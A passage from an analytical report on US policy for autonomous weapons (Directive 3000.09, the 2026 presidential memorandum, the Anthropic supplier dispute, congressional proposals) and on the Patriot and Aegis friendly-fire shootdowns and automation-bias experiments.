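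Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that regulation should consider whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as its degree of autonomy. Small changes in the inputs to a statistical system can produce very different outputs. By his criteria, the program that ranks buildings might need closer scrutiny than an older ship's gun that follows fixed rules, although the directive clearly covers only the gun.

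The directive mainly governs approval and has no disciplinary procedure, but it creates records, including the claimed exemption, the legal review, the test results and the certificate that operators were trained. An investigator could use these to work out which official accepted which risk, but the directive does not define when accepting a risk becomes an offense.

The public rarely sees such records. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security says the natural reading of the directive is that the military does not currently authorize offensive lethal autonomous weapons, but concedes that the Pentagon has made no direct statement. The directive only weakly supports that conclusion, because it sets out a way to approve such weapons and does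 not require officials to announce an approval.

### The order to rewrite it

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. The Pentagon had apparently published no new version by early December, so the public text is still the one Hicks approved. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The memorandum gives only broad instructions for the update, which must take account of rapidly changing AI, respect the chain of command and fit the president's wider policy of faster adoption.

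Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the update to change the definition of an autonomous weapon. They argue that the current definition depends on selecting and engaging targets, but people still apply it to the drone that delivers the explosive. In Ukraine, sending one small drone into a target can take three to six people, and both sides want software to do more of that work. Once a program can assign targets to hundreds of drones, the program makes the decision to strike. Bondar and Mande therefore want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or runs as command software.

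That would close a gap, because three officials could otherwise review every drone in a swarm without ever examining the program that commands it. But the proposal's scope is unclear. Bondar and Mande also say the directive should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction, which might include a program that allocates fuel to bombers. Their formal definition is much narrower and would still exclude the program that ranks buildings, because an officer approves each strike.

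Just Security argues for keeping the three categories and clarifying the boundaries between them. In its main example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target answers for the result. A clearer rule about when a target selection expires would help the commander before an attack and an investigator afterward.

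The article also calls for the Pentagon to decide where AI agents that plan operations fit, so the two proposals overlap. The repair to target groups is easier to write and test, but it would not address bad choices by a planning program before any weapon launches. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change."

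Under the presidential memorandum's "Accountability" section, commanders and agency heads remain responsible and accountable at every level of command. CSIS treats this as a reason to bring command software under the directive. However, the section ties that accountability to specific obligations not to use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and to respect privacy and civil liberties. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC calls the memorandum's treatment of such rights "lip service."

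A strike on the wrong aircraft is not on that list. The nearest provisions are under "Assurance," which requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable. Controllable means people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The memorandum also creates no right enforceable in court, so the family of a pilot killed by mistake could not base a claim on it.

### Anthropic's limits and the supplier clause

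While officials argued over what the directive should cover, Anthropic had already barred the Pentagon from using its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for models without such restrictions, and in February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person involved and that using them that way would endanger troops and civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research. Pentagon officials replied that they did not want to break the law, that existing law and policy already set the limits, and that a private company should not be able to veto military operations. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's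 products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts other contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

Much of this disagreement is about trust in the senior reviews. If Amodei was right about the models, a weapon built on one should have failed its tests, and his ban would have blocked only weapons that the reviewers would have rejected anyway. The ban adds protection only if the reviewers might be wrong, a deputy waives the reviews, or a later secretary weakens the directive. Pentagon officials asked the company to rely on a process whose results they do not publish. Their objection to a company veto is stronger where troops already depend on a system, because the company could then change what a unit can do in the middle of an operation.

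Anthropic sued in March. It filed in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On March 26 Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. On April 8 a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute while it considered the case. Neither ruling required the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, so neither settled whether a supplier's limits should bind a military customer that accepts the contract. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The dispute was still unresolved in October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.

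The White House memorandum supports the Pentagon's position on control. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or disable or degrade it. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, ties this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute, according to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

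The clause would protect a unit from losing its software during a battle, but it would also remove one way to stop a faulty system. If a supplier found that its model had begun to label ambulances as rocket launchers, it could warn the Pentagon but could not switch the model off. An official who kept the system running after the warning would bear more responsibility than the supplier.

### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

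Hegseth has meanwhile shortened some of the checks outside the directive. On September 28, 2026, he signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons and sensors. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials must treat delay in handling a request as an operational risk. The memo gives a central role to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work and will store test data and hazard assessments for the safety reviews.

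Lawyers should complete their review of a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals so that units can start while the paperwork continues. If nobody answers a request within 30 days, the unit must notify Hegseth's front office. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the task force.

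Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated November 5. He told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction," according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). He also changed how finished legal reviews reach the Pentagon's general counsel. They now go through the task force's legal advisor instead of a deputy general counsel named in the first version, which puts a lawyer from the organization charged with removing delays between the reviewers and the general counsel.

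The September memo does not change the rules on when units may use these weapons, according to a Pentagon release carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. It matters in a case like the air base because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend installations, such as the sergeant's gun, from review by under secretaries. The gun's main checks are therefore ordinary testing, safety and legal reviews, and the memo speeds up two of them.

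A base under attack has good reason to want this, and a second service gains little by repeating the first one's tests on the same gun. The risk is in deciding what counts as the same. A gun that passed its safety review at a desert base may be the same model as one at a base beside a civilian airport, but many more friendly aircraft will appear on the second gun's screen. Someone has to call that a material change, and under the memo that person may have to sign for the delay.

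### What Congress requires and what it might

Congress has so far required the Pentagon to report to it but has not required a particular degree of human control. The Congressional Research Service lists three reporting rules, each from an annual defense act. The fiscal 2024 act requires the secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. Committee members may therefore know about weapons unknown to the public, but none of these rules gives them a vote on an approval.

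Senators proposed firmer limits in June 2026. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to set requirements for human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons. Four days later, Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which covers design and safety. Kelly then added a provision to the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, with Kelly voting against it because of its cost.

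The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would write the Pentagon's review process into law, with testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central store of incident reports, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The incident reports could matter most after a failure. If one base's gun nearly fired on a friendly aircraft, bases with the same gun could learn of it before their own crews faced a similar situation.

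Small Wars Journal probably overstates the effect of Kelly's amendment when it says the measure would effectively override Trump's order by stopping the Pentagon from removing people from the decision to kill. The wording quoted by the Arms Control Association requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and systems that let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility," but neither phrase requires a person to approve each shot. A statute would prevent a secretary from dropping the standard by memo, but it would leave much of the dispute over what is appropriate unresolved. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks for a firmer requirement that service members hold final decision-making authority over the use of lethal autonomous weapons.

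The main objection to a fixed minimum is that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon. A rule requiring approval of each shot would disable the automatic mode of a ship's gun when missiles arrive by the dozen, and sailors could die. The US government also argued in a March 2018 paper that automated target identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and reduce the danger to civilians. Bondar and Mande add that Russia is learning from autonomous weapons in combat while the United States deliberates. These are serious arguments against requiring approval of every shot, but they have little force against Kelly's wording, which permits supervised weapons, or against a minimum that applies only to attacks on people.

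Other critics think the proposals do too little. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) find in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remain in protecting civilians. In September, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require large AI contractors to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reports.

Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that by late November the House had passed its own defense bill and lawmakers hoped to finish a final version before the end of the year. If negotiators drop Kelly's provision, a secretary of defense acting alone will still be able to rewrite the standard of human judgment and inform Congress up to 30 days afterwards.

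## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, nine years before the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. They hit a British Tornado on March 22 and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter on April 2. Both batteries had people at the controls. One crew approved its shot, while the other battery fired automatically after an officer gave an order he did not mean as an order to fire.

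### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. The radar detects an object, and software classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF query. The crew also considers information from other sources, such as the routes of friendly aircraft, and applies the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop". In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

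*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to intercept incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with air defense systems for more than 35 years, thinks the mode suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is cluttered and misidentification is more likely. The mode also gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

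When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the interception. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, and in 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on automation. The Army later cut its crews' training and experience.

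### The Tornado

On the night of March 22, the Tornado was the second of a pair flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's radar picked it up. The battery was there to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles and was not assigned to shoot at aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them.

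The crew had about a minute to decide, four times as long as the sergeant had in the air base example. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Patriot hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names them as Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, the pilot, and Flight Lieutenant David Williams, the navigator.

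Two identification checks could have saved the Tornado's crew. The battery's Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The inquiry thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Procedures existed for an aircraft without IFF, but the crew could not follow them without knowing about the fault.

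The other check was Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but the battery had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. According to the inquiry, this may explain why the codes were missing. If the power failure had disabled the Tornado's entire IFF system, the codes would not have helped. A fuller picture of the air traffic might have helped, because the battery's crew could have seen a friendly aircraft returning home with a broken radio.

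The crew was fully qualified but had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or how to spot false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any Patriot fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not launch. According to Hawley, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile on April 2 when there was none. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference, and Scharre (2016) adds in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that an unusual arrangement of radars in the field may have caused it.

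At battalion headquarters, the tactical director, the officer running the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a ready launcher would fire without another command, and the first available one did. He either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

The missile that killed the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears its target. Hawley thinks the seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked onto the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Scharre considers this explanation possible but unproven. The Defense Science Board (2005) says the aircraft itself was classified as a ballistic missile.

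How to prevent a repetition depends on which explanation is correct. If the software misread the fighter, better IFF might have corrected the error. If no aircraft produced the track, even a perfect IFF reply might have changed nothing, and the useful check would have been whether another radar could see the supposed missile. The standby order added a human decision, but it also failed because the person making that decision misunderstood what he was deciding.

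### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board found a complex chain of failures in the friendly-fire incidents but often had too little data to establish exact causes. It identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries, Aegis warships and radar aircraft could not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone." Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for this war. The board also counted a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

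The board nevertheless called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. An investigator who looks only at the two lost aircraft will miss that the same automation also helped protect troops on the ground.

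British investigators spread the blame more widely. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence lists the aircraft's faulty IFF, misleading instructions for aircrew, and flight routes drawn up without regard to where the Patriots were. It also criticizes the Patriot's classification criteria. Long before that night, programmers had based these on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them so broad that the battery was more likely to mistake an aircraft for a missile. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

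Hawley focuses more on the Army as an institution. The Army Research Laboratory, where he worked, studied the shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the air defense center at Fort Bliss. Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. The Army's own board of inquiry criticized training that relied on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. A crew could pass by following the procedure correctly, even if nobody had tested whether they could recognize when the procedure was wrong.

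Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of four cases to support his theory that early flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. Hawley's account of Pentagon purchasing supports this theory. He describes how officials fix detailed requirements at the start and leave most of the serious evaluation until the design is nearly complete, when changing it takes too much time and money. That helps explain why crews were given an automatic mode with so few chances to intervene, but it does not excuse the commanders who chose to use it.

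### Discipline and repairs

The only disciplinary proposal in these accounts concerned the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. The Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand him for failing to terminate the engagement, because it believed he had enough evidence after the launch to do so. Hawley objected that this was hindsight, and that crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley does not say whether the Army issued the reprimand. His objection is strong, but it would be stronger if all the director had done was believe a false track. The director also gave an order without knowing how the weapons under him would respond. Whether that was his fault depends on whether anyone had taught him how standby and automatic mode worked together.

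Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, briefed the Defense Science Board on the system's performance, but the board's published summary mentions no penalty or repayment. Neither the board nor the British inquiry dealt with compensation, which depends partly on legal immunity.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred batteries from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

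The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire, put scenarios like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially and still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Crews kept making the same sort of mistakes when operational tests departed from the script. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

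### A few missiles among 41,000 flights

Training crews to trust the software was statistically flawed because enemy missiles were so rare compared with friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) in the 30 days of the war, according to the Defense Science Board, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. At that ratio, software that correctly identifies nearly every aircraft can still produce many false alarms for every real missile it detects.

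Suppose the software wrongly labels a friendly flight as a missile once in every 10,000 sorties. This rate is an assumption, since the board did not publish one. Suppose also that the software catches every real missile. The share of alarms that are false is then:

false share = (sorties × error rate) ÷ (sorties × error rate + real missiles)

With 41,000 sorties, the software produces about 4.1 false alarms. Adding the nine real missiles makes 13.1 alarms, of which 31 percent are false. Other assumed rates give these results:

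| Assumed error rate | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 20,000 sorties | 2 | 9 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 sorties | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 41 | 9 | 82% |

In the last row, the software correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly flights, yet four out of five alarms are false. A crew that is told only the first figure will trust an alarm far more than it should.

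Patriots actually shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 percent, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable, according to Scharre. This record resembles the second row, but the true error rate was not necessarily 1 in 20,000. A false alarm does not always lead to a shot, and the F/A-18 case may have started with interference rather than a misread aircraft. Sorties are also an imperfect unit, because one flight could pass several of the roughly 60 batteries. The board estimated that a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft on possibly millions of occasions. Over two million such occasions, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two false alarms.

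The odds that an alarm was real may have been worse for anti-radiation missiles. The nine real targets were all ballistic missiles, and neither the board nor the British inquiry mentions Iraq firing any anti-radiation missiles. Narrower classification criteria would have reduced false alarms but risked missing a real missile that did not fit them. Whoever sets the criteria has to weigh these errors against each other, because the crew at the console cannot do so again in a minute.

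### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to this kind of advice. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether airplanes belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

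People changed their answers after 23 percent of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching depended on how much they already knew about AI. It was 20 percent for those with the least background, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. The differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. People who had done well during practice were less likely to switch.

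*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all these trials, including those in which the advice was correct, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

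The adviser's testing record also mattered more to the cadets than to the public group, for whom it made almost no difference. Cadets switched after 8.5 percent of recommendations from an adviser described as well tested and 4.6 percent from one described as still in testing. But they were no better at accepting good advice, and a Patriot crew that rejects a correct recommendation could let a missile through. Cadets rejected correct recommendations in 44.4 percent of trials, and the public did so in 45.1 percent.

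These results are the best direct evidence on soldiers' automation bias, though Kahn and colleagues concede that the results cannot show that training caused the difference. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did and knew more about AI. They also scored higher in practice, 77 percent to the public's 52 percent, although the difference in the results remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gives no warning.

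The cadets had an easier task than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they could see from the wings and tail that the AI was wrong. The crew had a symbol on a screen and an unanswered radio query. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A Patriot crew would therefore be more likely to trust the system when it was wrong if it had been right for months.

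### The supervisor as a safeguard

Part of the case for a human supervisor is that one can limit the damage when a weapon fails. Scharre argues that a weapon which needs approval for each shot has a natural fail-safe, because a person who sees it make a mistake can stop it before it repeats the mistake, whereas a fully autonomous weapon might keep firing until it ran out of missiles. The Patriot record gives this some support, since neither battery shot down a second aircraft and commanders intervened after each loss. But the supervisors did not prevent either battery's first mistake, and the intervention after the Tornado was shot down did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18.

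Scharre attributes the Tornado's loss to the failure of three systems: the software's target identification, the IFF and the human operator. These systems were much less independent than he describes. The software counted the missing IFF reply as one sign of a missile, and the crew then judged the track mainly by what the software displayed. The crew had almost no information that the software had not already used, so their check was unlikely to catch its errors.

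Attention was also a problem. General Vane, asking for help after the war, described the crew's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Operators who have watched a working machine all day need time to understand what is happening before they can take over, and a minute may not be enough. Hawley came to think it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. In his experience, officials considered the older requirement for "positive human control" satisfied by little more than "a warm body" at the console. "Positive human control", like "appropriate" in Directive 3000.09, had no clear definition.

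Hawley wants to keep automation, because a crew approving each shot could not cope with dozens of ballistic missiles at once. He would change the training and doctrine instead. He thinks crews should learn from hard cases when to trust the system, and stay in the job long enough to become experts. He points to organizations that manage dangerous and unpredictable work well, including air traffic control and the Navy's nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks, where people stay wary even after long periods without trouble. The West Point results fit this view, and so does the British finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Teaching crews a doctrine of waiting when they safely could, instead of engaging early, would have taken very little effort.

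Waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, however, and the crew could not tell from the screen alone whether it was. Training makes a supervisor more likely to doubt a wrong classification, but the crew still needs another source of information to check it against. The battery in Kuwait would have relied on its communications equipment for this, but that equipment was still in transit from the United States.

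## The Aegis warship shootdowns of 1988 and 2024

Aegis is the combat system that US Navy cruisers and destroyers use to track aircraft and missiles and shoot them down. On July 3, 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. In both cases the captain decided to fire, relying on information from Aegis and its operators, whereas a Patriot battery had fired automatically in April 2003. Official reviewers cleared the captain of the Vincennes but blamed the captain of the Gettysburg.

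### How a track gets an identity

A ship's radar measures an object's position, height and speed, and Aegis follows the object as a numbered track. The ship also sends IFF queries, which aircraft answer in one of several modes. Military aircraft use Mode II, civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, and American forces now also have an encrypted Mode 5.

Other ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities over a radio network called Link 16, and a second network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, merges their radar data. Software matches all this to the Aegis ship's own tracks, and a symbol on the display marks each track as friendly, hostile or unknown. If the matching fails, a friendly aircraft can appear as unknown even though its equipment works.

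The crew can change a symbol, and some judgments are theirs alone. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the Vincennes inquiry that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988).

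A captain decides in advance how much Aegis may do without human approval. Crews enter rules called doctrine statements, which tell the system how to treat a track that meets certain conditions. These conditions can include speed, height, direction and the lack of an IFF reply. One rule may only label the track, while another may prepare a shot for an operator to approve. In the most automatic setting, Aegis fires unless someone stops it. A captain who expects a mass of missiles from the north could allow automatic fire in that direction and forbid it to the south, where the carrier's jets come in to land.

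When people make the decision, the captain has authority to fire and may delegate it to the officer running the ship's combat information center. Gettysburg's captain also directed air and missile defense for a carrier strike group. Dhruv Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, explains in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026) that the group used "command by negation," in which a subordinate announces an action and carries it out unless a superior objects. The strike group's staff were therefore on the loop for Gettysburg's decisions, much as the sergeant at the air base was for her gun's.

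### Vincennes and Flight 655

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. The airliner was 27 minutes behind schedule and heading toward the ship. American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the July 4 weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

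The airliner was transmitting in Mode III, but an operator also read a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced the track as an F-14. The Mode II code may have come from another plane, because he had first pointed his IFF query at the airfield and the query did not follow the aircraft automatically. One officer suggested that the track might be an airliner, but nobody else in the combat information center questioned the F-14 label. Snopes reports that the crew sent seven radio warnings on emergency frequencies and none on the air traffic control frequencies that an airliner was most likely to answer.

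Aegis recorded the airliner climbing, and the plane was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. But in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, the crew member reporting its altitude said it was descending, as an attacker might. Three others also thought it was descending, though perhaps not independently. Investigators could not explain the error. *The Vicennes incident*, a study from the Naval Postgraduate School, examines whether the crew confused the airliner's computer-assigned track number with another aircraft's.

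Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reports that the crew was in combat for the first time that morning. Once people expected an F-14, they may have read or remembered the numbers to fit one. This was almost the reverse of automation bias, because the system's height data were correct and the crew believed one another instead. The Cove, an Australian Army website, suggests that Aegis might have classed the airliner as friendly if the crew had used an automatic mode. That is speculative, since even a correctly matched Mode III reply could have come from a military aircraft.

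Crowe concluded that Rogers had no other prudent option, "given what was in his mind at the time." He thought the errors had probably not changed the outcome, because Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as a threat. He put the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. He found no culpable conduct aboard the ship, and on his advice the secretary of defense withdrew an administrative censure of one officer. Crowe found that Aegis had worked as designed, but he wanted designers to separate crucial information from the rest and consider showing on the main display whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

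He was not an ideal judge, because shortly after the shootdown he had told the public that the plane was diving outside its normal air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that all of this was wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Other naval officers have criticized Rogers's conduct before the day of the shootdown. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, Captain Carlson describes an earlier encounter in which an officer feared that Rogers would provoke an Iranian warship, and headquarters in Bahrain took the frigate Sides out of Rogers's control. Some of the victims' families later sued.

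### Gettysburg and the returning jets

Gettysburg belonged to the strike group of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which entered the Red Sea on December 14, 2024, to fight the Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen that was attacking merchant ships. The cruiser had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025). A year later the Navy published a heavily redacted version of its 152-page investigation, which Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh had overseen. Shukla and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstruct the evening of December 21 from it, in Greenwich Mean Time:

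- **18:15** Gettysburg reported losing Link 16, just before the carrier launched its first strike on Houthi positions. The outage lasted about three hours.
- **18:21** A Navy radar plane reported three possible cruise missiles. The Houthis had responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.
- **20:03** The strike aircraft reported releasing their weapons, and the radar plane tracked eight more threats. Commanders gave some of the returning jets new work, defending the ships or refueling other aircraft.
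- **21:51** The last strike aircraft landed, but defensive fighters and tankers were still flying. People aboard Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft were back.
- **23:23** Gettysburg detected two tracks, which its crew took for anti-ship cruise missiles.
- **23:25** Gettysburg fired at the first track and, about 40 seconds later, at the second. Shukla puts the first launch a minute earlier.

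Both tracks were F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier. The first, a tanker, had descended to 2,000 feet, and its two-person crew was already talking to the carrier's approach controllers. They saw the missile rise from Gettysburg and thought it was chasing a drone. When it turned toward them, they ejected, and rescuers later picked them up.

The second jet was five nautical miles behind. Its crew saw the explosion, then a second missile that changed course to follow them. The pilot lit the afterburners and, with a hand on the ejection handle, told the weapons officer to wait one more second. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet before hitting the sea. Gettysburg had also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

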